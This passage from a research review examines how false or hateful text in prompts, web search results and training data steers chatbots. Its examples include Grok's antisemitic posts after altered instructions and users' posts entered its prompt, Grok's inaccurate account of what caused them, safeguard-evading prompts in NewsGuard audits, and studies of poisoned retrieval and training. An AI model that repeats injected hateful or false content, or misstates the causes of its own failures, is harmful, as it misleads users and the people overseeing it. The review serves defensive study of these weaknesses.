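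Appeals to authority made four models less robust on hateful posts, had no effect on one, and made Mistral 30 points more robust. A moderation system that accepts notes from "supervisors" in its prompt would be easier to mislead with Qwen 2.5-72B than with Mistral, but the effect varies too irregularly across models to support a general rule. All six models date from 2024, and none was a leading model at the time of the study.

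### Grok in July 2025

Hateful text in a prompt can lead a public chatbot to give hateful answers when other safeguards are missing. On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In a statement quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI blamed an update to software that feeds the bot, "independent of the underlying language model". The company said old code had let X users' posts, including extremist ones, influence Grok's replies for 16 hours.

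The update also changed the bot's instructions. xAI said that Grok had mistakenly received lines such as one telling it that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts*). The company said the bot had produced "unethical or controversial opinions to engage the user" (ARY News, *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts*).

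The posts and the instructions probably had different effects. Posts by extremists could supply the names, slogans and accusations that Grok repeated. The instructions could stop Grok from refusing or disputing such content as it usually would, because they told it not to fear giving offence. The posts alone are an unlikely cause, since Grok had been answering users on X before the update, when extremists were also posting there. The instructions alone may not be enough either, since a bot can be blunt without praising Hitler. Testing the same model on these posts and on ordinary posts, each with and without the new instructions, would measure the two effects.

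Musk's account resembles the deference explanation. PolitiFact quotes him as saying that the bot had been "too compliant to user prompts", which he attributed to it being too eager to please and therefore open to manipulation. Both Musk and the company have an interest in how the failure looks, and it suits them better to blame old code and other people's posts than the model. Grok's own explanation is even less reliable. On the evening of 8 July, it attributed the posts to "an earlier model iteration", which doesn't fit xAI's later statement that the model was not at fault.

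If xAI is right that the model had not changed, the episode is good evidence that text in the prompt can be enough to make a widely used chatbot hateful within hours. It is weaker evidence about the effect of arguments, because the reports describe a bot that took on the views and tone of the posts around it, and there was no baseline answer to a disputed question against which to measure steering. Microsoft's Twitter chatbot Tay had a similar failure in 2016, when users got it to post racist messages and the company took it offline within a day.

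### When an argument is both false and hateful

Lies about a group are often more useful to a manipulator than insults, because a lie can look like evidence. Suppose someone wants a model to say that the city should close Mill Street to cars, and blames group G for the street's accidents. In this invented case, drivers from group G caused two of the six injuries before the trial closure. A safety filter, a program that screens text before the model reads it, might look for abusive wording, check facts, or do both:

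| Argument in the prompt | Filter for abusive wording | Check of the facts |
|---|---|---|
| "Drivers from group G are [insult]." | Catches it | Has nothing to check |
| "Those [insult] from group G cause 70% of the injuries on Mill Street." | Catches it | Catches it if injury records are available |
| "The National Street Safety Institute found that drivers from group G cause 70% of the injuries on Mill Street." | Probably misses it | Catches it if injury records are available |
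| "Drivers from group G caused two of the six injuries on Mill Street." | Probably misses it | Passes it as accurate |

The third argument is probably the most dangerous because its wording gives the model no reason to refuse, it is directly relevant to the question, and nothing the model learned in training contradicts the figure. The fourth is accurate, so checking each claim separately would not reveal a problem, but it mentions only one group's drivers, and a reader may infer a tendency that two injuries can't establish.

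A filter that removes only abusive sentences could help the manipulator. If the second argument came as two sentences, an insult and a made-up percentage, the filter would delete the insult and leave the percentage, which would look more respectable on its own.

Giving a filter more context doesn't reliably solve this. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) compared a hate detector that received only a post with one that also received background written by a language model. The detector with background could miss a hateful post because the background made it look more like a description. It also wrongly flagged 187 harmless posts (4.4% of the harmless posts) that the simpler detector had passed. One of these was a warning about what joining a far-right group does to people, which the detector labeled hateful when it was given background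 on the group. A filter with this fault would remove some of the text that argues against hate.

Models may also recognise familiar slanders more easily than new ones. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, tested models in more than 25,000 chats (ADL, *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism*, 2026) between August and October 2025 (JNS, *Early enough to stop artificial intelligence from having social media's Jew-hatred problem*). Jewish Insider (2026) reports that models were generally better at identifying and discrediting old tropes, such as the claim that Jews control the media, than extremist theories or anti-Zionist content. Claude had the highest overall score, 80 out of 100.

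The comparison is imperfect because people disagree about when hostility to Zionism is antisemitic. The test also measured how models answered hateful material, not whether that material changed their answers to other questions. Still, the models' better results on old tropes fit the idea that models resist hateful claims partly because they have read many rebuttals of them. They would not have read any rebuttals of a newly invented statistic about group G.

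## What a little false or hateful text does among sound sources

A web search usually gives a chatbot several pages at once, and most of them may be sound. In *Context Engineering for Trustworthiness*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when only part of what a model reads is bad. Their Poisoned Context Testbed pairs 7,607 questions with short passages. Some passages are accurate and relevant, and the rest are bad in one of four ways.

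The fake news comes from LIAR, a collection of short statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, and from advertisements for invented companies. The hate speech comes from YouTube and Reddit comments. The non-factual passages contain an error about one simple fact. The fourth kind contains details, such as age or race, that the researchers defined as private. GPT-4o wrote the questions and the reference answers, and three annotators checked 100 examples of each kind.

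In one example, Gemma 2 2B was asked what position the American football player D'Qwell Jackson plays. It was given two passages that listed him as a goaltender, then three accurate ones, the first of which described him as a former linebacker. The model answered "Goaltender" and added that this was consistent with his having been a linebacker.

GPT-4o graded every answer from 1 to 5 on two measures, and the paper reports the scores out of 100. *Consistency* measures how closely the answer's meaning matches the reference answer. *Cleanliness* measures how well the answer avoids content from the bad passages, though an answer loses no points for mentioning a false claim to correct it. *Response quality* is the average of the two.

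### One bad passage in twenty

In the main experiment, the prompt always contained twenty passages, and Wang and colleagues raised the share of bad ones from 0% to 95% in steps of one passage. Models can favour text in certain positions, so the researchers rotated each passage through all the positions and averaged the results. These are the response-quality scores for three small models:

| Bad passages | Qwen2 1.5B | Phi-2 | Llama 3.2 1B |
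|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.1 | 72.1 | 74.0 |
| 5% (one passage) | 61.9 | 66.0 | 67.0 |
| 10% | 59.2 | 64.0 | 68.0 |
| 25% | 59.3 | 63.7 | 67.0 |
| 50% | 55.2 | 64.2 | 66.0 |
| 75% | 54.3 | 63.3 | 68.0 |
| 95% | 47.8 | 52.5 | 66.0 |

Qwen2's score fell 12.2 points with the first bad passage and another 14.1 with the next eighteen combined. Llama's fell 7 points with the first passage and only one more point with all the others. The scores are noisy, since Qwen2's also rose from 54.6 at 15% to 59.3 at 25%, but an early drop in all three models is unlikely to be due to chance.

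Wang and colleagues also report that GPT-4o's response quality fell by 23% when they put one piece of fake news among twenty accurate passages. The paper gives this figure only in its introduction and reports no scores to support it. The drop is also surprisingly large, since the first bad passage lowered Qwen2's score by 16% and the other two models' scores by less than 10%, and GPT-4o is far more capable than any of them. Relying on the 23% without the underlying results would be unwise.

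GPT-4o may also have graded too strictly. In a check on 100 samples, people graded some of Gemma's answers too. By GPT-4o's grades, adding a mixture of accurate passages and fake news lowered Gemma's cleanliness from 88.8 to 55.3. By the human grades, it fell from 86.0 to 70.0, about half as much. Wang and colleagues say the two sets of grades generally agree, which is true for consistency but not for this drop in cleanliness.

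### Fake news and hate speech

A second experiment used a fixed mixture of three accurate passages and two bad ones. The table shows cleanliness with no passages in the prompt and then with the mixture:

| Model | Fake news | Hate speech | Non-factual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 75.5 → 53.0 | 98.7 → 92.4 | 96.0 → 44.8 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 83.3 → 51.2 | 98.6 → 90.9 | 97.5 → 30.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 88.8 → 55.3 | 99.4 → 88.7 | 97.8 → 50.0 |
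| Llama 3.2 1B | 84.9 → 64.8 | 98.8 → 93.6 | 98.6 → 56.4 |

Fake news lowered cleanliness by 27 points on average and hate speech by about 7. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to earlier safety training, which may be part of the reason, but they also told GPT-4o to write hate-speech questions that were "indirectly related" to the hateful comment and whose correct answers had nothing to do with it. In one example, the comment calls women's sports a joke, and the question is why women's sports get less media coverage. The fake-news passages, by contrast, usually answer their questions directly. Since relevance strongly affects which text a model uses, the hateful passages would probably have shown up less in the answers even in a model with no safety training.

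Some of the comments aren't hate speech in the sense of attacking a group. The printed examples include a complaint that society is broken and everyone is to blame, and a suggestion that reporters should carry pistols. Qwen2 repeated a debatable policy idea when it listed arming reporters among several safety measures, but the grader would still have had reason to deduct points for hate speech. So the high cleanliness scores are weak evidence that models resist hateful arguments.

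The mixture's effect on consistency, or how closely answers match the reference, depended on the kind of false text. With two fake news passages and three accurate ones, all four models scored 15 to 24 points higher than with no passages, so the accurate passages helped more than the false ones hurt. With non-factual statements in place of fake news, consistency fell in every model, for example from 49.8 to 29.0 in Qwen2. This may be because these questions ask for a single fact, and the false passages state a wrong answer outright, while the accurate ones may only imply the right one.

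### A contaminated answer and a changed one

Averaging the two scores hides this. Qwen2's response quality was higher with no passages (64.7) than with the fake-news mixture (57.0), but judged by consistency alone, it did much better with the mixture. A developer deciding whether to let the model search the web would reach opposite conclusions depending on which measure they used.

Neither score measures steering. Suppose a model's baseline answer on Mill Street is "no", and with the invented institute's claim in the prompt it replies, "No, because the shops would lose income, although one study found 70% fewer injuries." Its cleanliness would fall because it repeated a fabrication, but its viewpoint hasn't changed. If it had replied with a bare "yes" instead, the fabrication would have steered it, but a grader would have found little trace of the fabrication in the answer. Consistency can't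 measure steering on a polemic question either, because there is no correct answer to compare with.

Most of the passages aren't arguments either. A false statement about an actress's mother tongue, for example, gives no reasons. The passages with private data may also be true. One question is how many hours a week someone named Zoey works. A model that answers "40", the figure given in the prompt, gets a low score because the reference answer is "I don't know".

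### A rule from animal learning

Wang and colleagues explain the early drop with the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner devised in 1972 to describe how animals learn that a cue, such as a light, predicts an outcome, such as food. In the form Wang and colleagues use, one more experience with cue *i* changes its strength *Vᵢ* by

ΔVᵢ = αᵢ · β · (λ − Vᵢ − γ · Σ Vⱼ), summing over all the other cues *j*.

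Here αᵢ is how noticeable the cue is, β is the speed of learning, and λ is the maximum combined strength of all the cues. The factor γ sets how much the other cues count, and is normally 1. If αβ is 0.4, λ is 1 and a light that signals food already has a strength of 0.9, a new tone that appears with the light gains only 0.4 × (1 − 0 − 0.9) = 0.04, because the animal already expects food. Without the light, the tone would have gained 0.4.

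For a language model, *Vᵢ* becomes the probability that the output draws on passages of type *i*. These probabilities add up to about 1, and λ is also 1, so all the other types together have a strength of 1 − Vᵢ. Putting this into the rule gives

ΔVᵢ = αᵢβ · [(1 − Vᵢ) − γ(1 − Vᵢ)] = αᵢβ · (1 − γ) · (1 − Vᵢ).

The published formula is different. It divides αᵢβ by (1 − γ), where the algebra requires multiplication. This is a mistake in the paper.

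An example shows the size of the error. If false text has a strength of 0.05 and sound text 0.95, with αβ = 0.4 and γ = 0.5, one more false passage adds 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.19. False text rises to 0.24 and sound text falls to 0.76. If false text had started at 0.60, the same passage would have added only 0.08. Dividing by γ, as in the published version, would make the first gain 0.76 instead of 0.19, and a single passage would raise false text's share of the output to 81%.

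The mistake probably does little harm to the fitted curves, because the researchers estimated the coefficients from the models' responses, and for a fixed number of passages everything in front of (1 − Vᵢ) is one constant. It matters more for the interpretation. With γ at its usual value of 1, the correct formula gives no change, because the existing cues already use up all the available strength. The conclusion that rare text gains the most influence therefore depends on making γ smaller than 1, and the standard rule doesn't predict it. The tone that gains almost nothing beside a familiar light suggests the opposite.

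The curves that matched the rule also had little to do with falsehood. The printed prompt asks a model to act as an advertising analyst, read advertisements for two car rental companies and state the probability of choosing each. A good fit there shows that each extra advertisement adds less than the one before, a pattern many other formulas would also produce.

Repetition is a simpler explanation for the early drop. To fill twenty places, Wang and colleagues reused a handful of sentences with different source labels. In one printed prompt, the twelve sound passages are three sentences repeated four times each, with labels such as "United Nations" and "World Bank". The eight bad ones are two sentences repeated under names such as 4chan and Infowars. The first bad passage introduces a new claim and the next may add a variant, but the rest are copies, which would explain why they change the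 answer little.

A worse problem with that same prompt is that its sound and supposedly bad passages agree. The question is whether Barack Obama's margin of victory in a congressional district rose or fell between 2008 and 2012. The sound passages give margins of 8.2 and then 5.6 points, and the others state that the margin decreased. A model that answered correctly could therefore have lost points for contamination.

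Wang and colleagues say they found a similar pattern when they put faulty blocks of code among correct ones and asked for a program. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score fell from 100 to 90 when 5% of the blocks were faulty. But the score didn't level off as the rule predicts it would; it fell 27 points by the time 45% of the blocks were faulty and another 35 by 95%.

### Whether accurate documents restore the answer

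If rare text had an outsized influence, one accurate document among many false ones should help a great deal. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) ran relevant experiments with health questions whose answers are established by medical evidence. They measured whether the model's verdict was correct, which is closer to steering than cleanliness is. Their most effective false documents were a fairly pure form of deliberate misinformation, written by a language model that received only the question and the wrong answer to argue for.

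The results below are for GPT-4.1 on general health questions, phrased by a user who already leaned toward the correct answer:

| Documents in the prompt | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| None | 92.5% |
| One fabricated | 1.7% |
| One accurate, then one fabricated | 39.1% |
| One fabricated, then one accurate | 45.0% |
| Eight accurate extracts, two fabricated | about 100% |
| Eight fabricated extracts, two accurate | 4.35% |

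A single fabricated document almost eliminated correct verdicts. Adding one accurate document recovered less than half of the loss, whichever document came first. On disputed issues, a single dissenting argument sometimes produced a much larger recovery. With ten extracts, the verdict matched the majority, whether the majority was accurate or fabricated. Two accurate extracts had very little effect against eight fabricated ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that rare content has outsized influence. The ten-extract results come from only about two dozen questions, and the majority always came first in the prompt, though order had little effect when there were only two documents.

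These results don't necessarily contradict the testbed's. A model could repeat a detail from two fabricated extracts and still reach the right verdict, and only the cleanliness score would reflect this. So a small amount of false text may often add false details to an answer without changing its conclusion.

The comparison also depends on who wrote the false document and what the model already knew. When the user's question was neutral, false documents written by people lowered GPT-4.1's score from 88.9% to 37.7%, while fabricated ones lowered it to 4.4%. On Covid questions, 19.2% of verdicts were correct after a fabricated document. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers trained models especially hard against Covid misinformation. GPT-5, the newest model they tested, was no safer on general health questions, getting 2.6% right after a fabricated document.

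Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, varied the proportion more gradually. The test used 100 questions that invite common misconceptions, with three passages for each. GPT-4o answered 74 correctly when it had no passages. The published rates correspond to these numbers of lost answers among the 74:

| False passages out of three | Correct answers lost by GPT-4o |
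|---|---|
| 0 | 28 |
| 1 | 31 |
| 2 | 34 |
| 3 | 42 |

The model lost three answers when the first false passage was added and another eight when the third was added, so there is no sign of a steep early drop. Surprisingly, it lost 28 answers with no false passages. Yigit-Sert had taken the clean passages from Wikipedia automatically, and some may not have contained the answer, but the prompt instructed the model to use them anyway. Without this control, a reader might attribute all 42 lost answers to false text, though the model lost only 14 more than it did with clean passages.

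*FutureBench* (2026) avoids much of this problem. Each question comes with a passage that contains the correct answer, one that contains a planted wrong answer and one that contains neither. All three are the same length and written in a similar news style, so a model can't choose between them by how they look. But the mixture is always one of each, so the results can't show how the effect changes with the proportion of false text.

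### Copies and independent sources

Counting passages also assumes that each one is a separate source. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested this with 13 downloadable models and invented facts about invented people and places, so that training could not favour either answer. They put two conflicting tables in the prompt and measured how attributing the tables to different sources changed the probability of each answer. Most models preferred a government agency or a newspaper to an individual or a social media account.

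Repetition reversed the models' preference for the government agency. When two social media users supplied identical tables, all 13 models favoured them over the agency. They did the same when the second table was a copy from the same user, which added no evidence. But when one table carried both users' names, the models stayed with the agency. How often the text appeared affected their choices far more than how many people were behind it. Telling models to assess credibility and ignore repetition helped, but in most cases not enough to restore their original preferences.

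The model had to choose between two equally plausible answers, and a model with relevant knowledge might be harder to sway. Still, the result suggests that accurate passages may protect a model partly because there are many of them. If so, someone who wants a chatbot to repeat the invented 70% figure for Mill Street could gain influence by posting the same page several times, without inventing a second study.

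## How false claims reach chatbots through web search

On 17 January 2025, Russia attacked the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih, and Russian state media reported that the strike had killed a Danish F-16 pilot named Jepp Hansen. Denmark's military command said it had no F-16 instructor of that name. Several chatbots, including Meta's, still repeated the story as fact. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) presents this as a clear example of how a made-up story gets into a chatbot's answers. Sadeghi is an editor at NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sites and audits chatbots.

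### From a false story to an answer

Before the attack, a search for "Jepp Hansen" would have found little besides an obscure nineteenth-century Danish American. Then state media published a story about an invented pilot of that name, and other sites copied it. When somebody asks a chatbot about Hansen, its search software looks for pages that match the name. Most of those pages now contain that story, and few reliable outlets have written about the pilot. The software puts what it finds in the prompt, so the model answers from a one-sided set of sources.

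Researchers call this shortage of reliable pages a data void. Sadeghi quotes Microsoft researchers, who use the term where the available information "is limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". A void can be as narrow as one invented pilot, even when the same chatbots can answer well about the war in general. When NewsGuard asked about the massacre in Bucha, which newspapers had covered in many languages, every chatbot except China's DeepSeek correctly called it a Russian atrocity.

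Copying probably makes a void worse, given the extra weight that models put on repeated text in the experiment by Schuster and colleagues.

Web search still helps chatbots a lot overall. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested chatbots with questions drawn from BBC articles, and switching off search cut accuracy by 31–46%. More than 70% of the errors came from fetching the wrong page or missing the relevant one. In Hindi, for example, models often retrieved English pages whose details differed from the Hindi original. These stories were well indexed, though, so the results apply to searches where good pages exist.

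### Text found by search and text absorbed in training

False text can also enter a model's training data. People use "LLM grooming" for both this route and web search, which causes confusion because the two have different effects. A page found by search affects an answer only while it is in the prompt. Text absorbed in training changes the model itself, so it can affect answers even when the prompt contains nothing false. *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* (Hendrix, 2026) describes a *Nature* article on how state control of the media, particularly in China, can influence models through their training data.

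In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false content and compared them with models trained on matching true content. At the dose of 1,000, the models gave the planted answer to direct questions 95.8–100% of the time. But in a card game that depended on the same facts, they made the planted choice only 1.7–14.4 percentage points more often. Training on corrections then restored the right fact but not the decisions that depended on it.

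An auditor can check whether a false claim came from web search by asking the same question with search switched off. Testing new claims also helps, because few models could have been trained on them. NewsGuard tests claims in the month they are spreading, so its audits mostly test how models handle false text from the web and false assumptions in the question.

### More answers, and more false ones

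NewsGuard's August 2025 audit tested ten chatbots on ten false claims. Desmarais reports in *Which AI chatbot spews the most false information?* that NewsGuard used three kinds of prompt for each claim: a neutral one, one that assumed the claim was true, and a malicious one written to get around the chatbot's safeguards. Each chatbot therefore gave 30 answers.

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares the results with those of August 2024. The share of debunks here is what remains after subtracting the other two:

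| Response | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Did not answer | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 65% |

Chatbots both spread and debunked more falsehoods in the same year because they had stopped declining to answer. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) recounts that in 2024 developers had trained most chatbots to decline most questions about news and politics. The chatbots then gained web search and began to answer everything. NewsGuard (2025) acknowledged in its press release that the failure rate fell from 49% to 35% if refusals count as failures.

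The totals are not enough to determine how much of the 17-point rise came from chatbots answering more prompts. In 2024 they answered 69% of prompts and gave false answers to 18% of all prompts, so about 26% of their answers were false. If they had answered every prompt at that error rate, the false share would have risen from 18% to 26%, which is about half of the increase, and worse answers would explain the rest. But the chatbots may have been refusing the hardest questions. If results on the prompts they used to answer did not change, the 31% they used to refuse account for the whole rise, with 17 points becoming falsehoods and 14 becoming debunks.

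They also fit a third explanation, that August 2025 was an unlucky month. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) put the false share at 20%, with 5% non-responses. One month later the false share was 35%, a jump almost as large as the one NewsGuard reported for the year. The combined rate of false answers and non-responses had also moved sharply, from 40% in June to 25% in July. With ten claims in an audit, a single claim that every chatbot repeats adds ten percentage points to the false share. In August, six of the ten chatbots repeated the false claim that the Moldovan parliament's leader, Igor Grosu, had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. The claim came from a fabricated report with AI-generated audio, and several of the six linked to Russian propaganda sites.

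The scores of individual chatbots are even noisier. Inflection's Pi repeated falsehoods in 17 answers (57%) and Claude in 3 (10%), which is a big gap even in a small test, but Gemini's increase from 7% to 17% is a difference of only three answers. The audits are therefore good evidence that popular chatbots often repeated new falsehoods, but they are too noisy to show a trend reliably. In January 2026, the share of answers that repeated falsehoods was a little over 28% across 11 chatbots, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

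None of these figures measures how much search results changed the chatbots' answers. NewsGuard's totals include no answers given without search for comparison, and they count wrong answers to plain questions together with cases where a chatbot complied with a malicious request.

### When a refusal counts as a failure

NewsGuard audited seven Chinese chatbots and found that they failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western chatbots (Lin and Blachez, *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail*, August 2026). The difference was mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to discuss subjects sensitive to Beijing.

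The 53% uses the broader definition of failure, which includes refusals to answer, so it is comparable to 35% for August 2025 or 49% for August 2024. A chatbot that says nothing about Taiwan leaves its user uninformed, and if the user has just read a false story, they may be more likely to keep believing it. But the chatbot hasn't adopted the false claim, so refusals should be counted separately when measuring whether false arguments change models' answers.

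Other evidence suggests that developers' restrictions cause some of this silence. *Do language models favor their home countries?* examines the reasoning that DeepSeek's model wrote before rating China's leader, Xi Jinping. In that reasoning, the model routinely mentioned avoiding "sensitive topics" such as Taiwan and Xinjiang, which it then left out of its answer. Lin and Blachez warn that Western businesses are adopting the models behind these chatbots. If the refusals come partly from filters in the chatbot service, a business that runs the model without that service may get fewer refusals, and perhaps more falsehoods in their place.

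### Chatbots against search engines

A person who distrusts chatbots and uses an ordinary search engine instead faces the same data void. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a comparison of the two that NPR, the American public radio network, published later in August 2026. Two NewsGuard researchers wrote 30 questions about false stories that Russia, China and Iran had pushed between December 2025 and July 2026. NPR entered the questions into six chatbots and four search engines and collected 180 chatbot answers, 120 first pages of search results and 62 AI summaries that appeared above the results.

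Russia had shelled the thousand-year-old Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra monastery, and accounts aligned with the Kremlin had blamed Ukraine. One question was why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, and every chatbot identified the premise as false.

The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time and failed to challenge them in 12 answers, or 7%. The search engines did worse, failing on 18 pages, or 15%, despite a rather generous standard. NPR counted a page as a failure if its relevant links offered only false information, so a page with one correct link among several false ones passed, even though a reader might click on a false one.

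Three-quarters of the chatbot answers clearly debunked the story, and 7% let it stand. The remaining answers, roughly 33, did neither. Counting them as failures would raise the chatbots' failure rate from 7% to about 25%, so anyone comparing this test with another needs to know whether each test counted such answers as failures.

A Google spokesperson objected to the method, saying that many of the responses classed as failures still gave useful context and links, and that the questions were "rare" rather than representative. The second objection is fair if the results are used to make claims about everyday use. But data voids occur with rare questions, so a test of typical questions would largely miss the problem.

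The AI summaries debunked most of the stories but did worse than the ordinary links. Google's summaries appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and were mostly right. Bing's appeared for fewer than half and failed on most of those. Microsoft replied that its AI responses are grounded in search results, but that doesn't help if the results are false. The chatbots with web access presumably retrieved similar pages, so the better ones must have used something else as well, such as knowledge from training, a second search or closer scrutiny of the sources.

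Chatbots could still get a source wrong. Meta AI attributed a false claim about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The claim came from a video that imitated the magazine.

The 7% is far below the 35% of August 2025, but this doesn't establish that chatbots improved fivefold. Some of the stories were up to eight months old when NPR asked about them, so journalists had time to write corrections. NewsGuard's regular audits test chatbots on stories that are still new, when reliable information about them is scarcest.

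### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 Kremlin-backed websites that republish tens of thousands of articles a week from Russian state media and similar sources. In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories the network had spread. It used three prompt styles and collected 450 responses, according to infoDOCKET's *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). NewsGuard reported that the chatbots repeated the stories 33% of the time and that seven of them cited Pravda articles directly. It concluded that Russia was grooming AI models.

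In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues got a very different result. On 22 April 2025 they gave 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, with four runs of each chatbot from Manchester and four from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to back a falsehood. About a third of the other answers with Pravda links presented the network as one side of "conflicting reports", which gives it more credit than it deserves.

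The pattern of citations is more informative than the averages. Each prompt went in 32 times, so the numbers work out as follows:

| Type of prompt | Answers | Answers citing Pravda |
|---|---|---|
| Five taken from NewsGuard's report | 160 | 14 |
| Three on widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 |
| Five matching obscure Pravda stories | 160 | 20 |

Pravda sites appeared only where other coverage was thin, as the data-void explanation predicts. Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would have produced citations of these sites across all types of prompt.

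That argument works better against grooming through training than against grooming through search. If a network floods the web with pages, a search will return newspaper articles on subjects that newspapers cover and the network's pages on subjects they don't. This would produce exactly the pattern in the table. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could aim at particular voids, but they point out that Pravda translates everything in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered it. This is a reasonable argument about the network's strategy, but the strategy matters little to someone who gets a Pravda article in an answer. Riddle, a website on Russian affairs, also sees no contradiction between the two sets of findings.

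The gap between 33% and 5% has several likely causes. Alyukov and colleagues say that NewsGuard used obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters, published neither its full prompts nor its scoring rules, and counted claims that chatbots repeated together with claims that they flagged as disinformation. According to flyingpenguin's blog post *Haversack of RAG*, NewsGuard confirmed to Swiss reporters that a chatbot only had to agree with the falsehood in the question for its answer to count. If so, some of the 33% may be due to sycophancy or the wording of the questions, not to Pravda.

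NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends leading and malicious prompts because they test chatbots where the stakes are highest. It adds that a later replication will get different results because chatbots start to cite new debunks. That could apply here, since the second test came nearly seven weeks after news outlets first reported NewsGuard's findings on the same network. The two sides could both be right, and no one can now rerun the original prompts in the original month.

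The smaller figure has weaknesses too. It comes from only 13 prompts, which is few even when each is repeated. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported falsehoods, and Copilot gave almost all the Pravda citations, so testing four different chatbots could have changed both rates considerably.

NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells data to AI companies. Sadeghi's article promotes FAILSafe, a NewsGuard product that supplies debunks as guardrails for chatbots and tracks propaganda sites so that developers can exclude them. NewsGuard's *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian Infection* reports an experiment with the company's own data. This interest doesn't make the 33% figure wrong, but it is a good reason to want the prompts published. Russian propagandists also gain from appearing to influence chatbots. One of them, John Mark Dougan,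 told a Moscow meeting that "we can actually change worldwide AI". Alyukov and colleagues note that such campaigns exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

A study by Demos, a British think tank, supports part of each position. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reports in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that the researchers tested five models using 50 stories from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenaries. All five models cited the group favourably at least sometimes. The models endorsed its material or treated it as a legitimate part of the debate in 16.6% of answers, and in another 30.9% they discussed the topic without mentioning that the source was under sanctions. They rejected the claims in some way in 52%.

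One of the false stories was that Ukraine was putting dead soldiers into meat products. Serious newspapers have little reason to discuss such a lurid story, which may be why a search finds mainly pages by the people who made it up. OpenAI objected that the model tested, GPT-4.1 Mini, was retired and had only been available to developers. Mistral objected that a raw model lacks the checks in its finished product. The 16.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate for today's chatbots, though it does apply to businesses that built services on such models.

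Blocking the known sites would not solve the problem. Sadeghi writes that by May 2025 some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda but repeated the same stories from other Russian propaganda sites.

### Whether a fact-check fills the void

Publishing rebuttals should help if false stories succeed because nobody has answered them. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and other researchers examined this in *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation*. They collected 2,268 responses from four leading models to 63 fabrications by eight influence operations. The models rejected the fabrication in 81% of responses and repeated it in 3%. The remaining 16% would have left a reader unable to tell whether the story was true.

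Models rejected false stories 93% of the time when at least one certified fact-checking organisation had debunked them, and 76% of the time when none had. The overall rejection rate was 81%, which implies that fact-checkers had debunked fewer than a third of the 63 fabricated stories.

Some of the 17-point difference may come from ordinary news coverage rather than the fact-checks. Fact-checkers tend to choose stories that are already spreading widely, and such stories also attract news coverage that would help a model. But Wack and colleagues also found, in an analysis they call exploratory, that models repeated the particular vocabulary of published corrections when those corrections had appeared in time for training. This suggests that a fact-check can protect a model by entering its training data, which is also how false text becomes so persistent.

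Suppose, in the log-odds model, that a correction absorbed in training lowers the probability of a false answer from 30% to 5%, and that each false page in the prompt multiplies the odds of a false answer by four. One false page then raises the probability to 17%, compared with 63% without the correction. Three false pages that each add something new raise it to 77% even with the correction. The correction makes the model harder to mislead, but a search that returns enough false pages and no true ones could still mislead it.

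Chatbots do not always use a correction once it is online. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about fake images and false claims before and after it published articles on them, and several gave misinformation both times. If search does not return the correction, or the model does not use it, the model's sources remain as one-sided as before.

Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines should detect data voids and warn the chatbots that use their results. Google already shows such warnings to people, though inconsistently. These warnings can appear sooner than a fact-check. A warning that almost no established source mentions Jepp Hansen would have been accurate on the day the story appeared, before anyone had asked the Danish military about it.

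## How models can be taught to resist bad arguments and accept good ones

Warning a model that hardly any established source mentions Jepp Hansen helps only if the model then gives the story less weight. Developers can try to make it do this by instructing it, training it further or sorting the documents before it answers. Making a model harder to persuade only of falsehoods is much more difficult than making it harder to persuade in general, which is fairly easy.

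### Two measures

Resistance is the share of correct answers that a model keeps under misleading persuasion. Receptiveness is the share of wrong answers that it changes under corrective persuasion. Suppose three models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, and a user then argues for a wrong answer on those 60 and for the right answer on the other 40:

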